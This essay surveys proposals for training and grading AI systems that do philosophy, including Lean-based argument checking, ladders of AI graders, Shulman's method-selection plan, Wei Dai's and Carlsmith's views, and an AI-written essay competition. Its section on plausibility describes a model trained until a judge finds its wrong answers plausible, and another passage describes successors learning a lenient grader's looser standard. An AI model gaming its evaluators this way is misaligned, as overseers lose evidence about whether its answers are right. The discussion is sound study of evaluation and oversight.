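Computers can check part of an argument. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, so that someone can object to either. Its prototype uses Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Lean could confirm that Gettier's conclusion follows from his premises, but not the premise that Smith, the man in his example, doesn't know. Clay has asked philosophers to help decide what would count as success for the system.

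### The ladder of evaluators

Human graders will be less useful if AI systems start to reason better than humans. In the July 2026 essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog calls the plan to have each generation of AI systems grade the next an "escalating ladder". The graders assess reasoning skill, not whether they agree with the conclusions, though concluding that the Earth is flat, for example, would be evidence of bad reasoning.

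The plan requires graders at every step to recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is easier to recognise the excellence of work by Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, than to produce work as good. A commenter on the essay at Forethought replied that this is not at all obvious. The leniency of Drucker and Mahowald's model judge gives some reason to worry. If that model graded the next generation, the new models would learn to meet its looser standard, and the generation after that would learn from them.

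Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of models and trusting them where they converge. Their agreement would be good evidence if they reached it independently. But models trained on the same books may agree because of that, just as refuters who know the same stories tend to miss the same flaws. The essay also concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case grading their skill would never settle which is right.

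### Choosing a method by its record

The same essay describes a different plan, suggested by Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would then compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask the most successful ones about philosophy.

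This would give developers a way to choose how much weight to put on simplicity, fit with cases and the other criteria. If the systems that write off one measurement in twenty as a mistake turned out to be the best forecasters, that would be some reason to let a theory of knowledge get one verdict in twenty wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that a good method for checkable questions may be a bad one for other questions. Reasoning about checkable questions may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. In science, we can also measure a suspicious data point again with a better instrument, but we have no better instrument for deciding whether Smith knows.

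Two methods might also have equally good records and still disagree about knowledge. Their records would then not settle which analysis is correct, just as the verdicts on discussed cases don't, because those verdicts fit many incompatible analyses.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. A reader at Forethought suggested we could do better by working out how checkable questions differ from philosophical ones and adjusting for that. One reply was that we could also test the systems on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident about. The reader answered that we should also ask whether the systems' basic principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and that calling some philosophical answers "right" assumes we already have a method for finding them.

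### Plausibility as a test and as a target

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, objects to any plan that trains AI systems to give answers people find plausible. He argues that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find many incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. His examples are the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions. Optimising for plausibility therefore gives us little assurance of reaching the truth.

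Suppose one answer in five is right, and a judge finds 90% of right answers plausible but only 10% of wrong ones. If she finds an answer plausible, the probability that it is right is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Now suppose a developer trains the model until she finds 90% of its wrong answers plausible too. Her approval is then no evidence that an answer is right, and the probability falls back to 20%.

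Dai would prefer to train the system without aiming directly at plausibility, have an independent reason to think it is good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to detect errors. Ideally, he thinks, we would first understand what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. Shulman's plan might supply the independent reason, if good methods transfer. Dai's advice also suggests leaving some of the six additions out of the reward. For example, a developer could train a proposer on survival and length, and reserve the cases that separate two survivors for auditing the result.

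One reply to Dai was that we can't avoid optimising for plausibility, because people do it whenever they think. A philosopher keeps the ideas that seem right to her and drops the others. But the person who replied also granted that some of the danger comes from a gap in ability between whoever produces the ideas and whoever judges them. There is no such gap when a philosopher judges her own ideas, but there would be a large one if a human judged the ideas of a much more capable model.

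### What people would endorse on reflection

In January 2026, Carlsmith proposed a different target, "human-like philosophy", in which AI systems extend our concepts to new situations in ways we would endorse on reflection. He suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept, so meeting this target may not be the same as getting the right answer. For example, there may be no correct answer to whether our moral principles allow medical experiments on pigs, but we may still care how AI systems answer. If this is the target, a definition that survives a panel's first verdicts has passed only an early test, because people might revise those verdicts after weighing them against principles and simplicity.

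Carlsmith also sets a lower standard for a concept than a philosophical analysis is meant to meet. An AI system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty may behave honestly in every situation it meets, even though its concept differs from ours elsewhere. A far-fetched counterexample would then do little harm. But he adds that small differences matter most in subtle cases, such as manipulation, where our own judgement is least secure.

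He expects highly capable systems to know how people would reason, and thinks the harder problem is getting them to reason that way when they act. Among other things, he recommends training them on examples of good philosophical reasoning in practice, in which someone works out how a principle applies to an unfamiliar situation. Such examples would show a system how to weigh a verdict against a principle, whereas a refutation signal shows only that one of the two was rejected.

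Dai's point about paths is a problem for this target too. If reflection can lead people to different conclusions depending on where they start, there may be many philosophies that some people would endorse. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow, which he leaves open.

### Asking philosophers to judge

Philosophers have started to grade the work of AI systems in public. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised the *AI Philosophy Competition*, with funding from Forethought, for essays written mainly by AI on any philosophical topic. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Herman Cappelen. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays, each with a report on how they produced it, and $5,000 of the $11,000 in prizes is for creative methods. The reports could help show which methods of producing philosophy with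 a language model work best, though if an entrant generates a hundred essays and submits the best one, the result also depends on her own judgement.

A human must give a real name and email address for every entry. In *A Request from an AI*, Justin Weinberg (2026), who edits the philosophy site Daily Nous and is not the Jonathan Weinberg of earlier sections, published a complaint about this rule from an AI agent that had an essay but nobody to submit it. The Marc Sanders Foundation has since announced a one-off 2027 prize in the philosophy of mind that allows AI assistance and requires authors to remove anything that would reveal whether they used it.

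The competition will award prizes to the essays its judges find most impressive, so the results will be evidence about what experts find plausible. That evidence is still useful if the entrants' models have not trained on these judges' opinions. There are no results yet, as the organisers plan to announce the winners at the end of January 2027.
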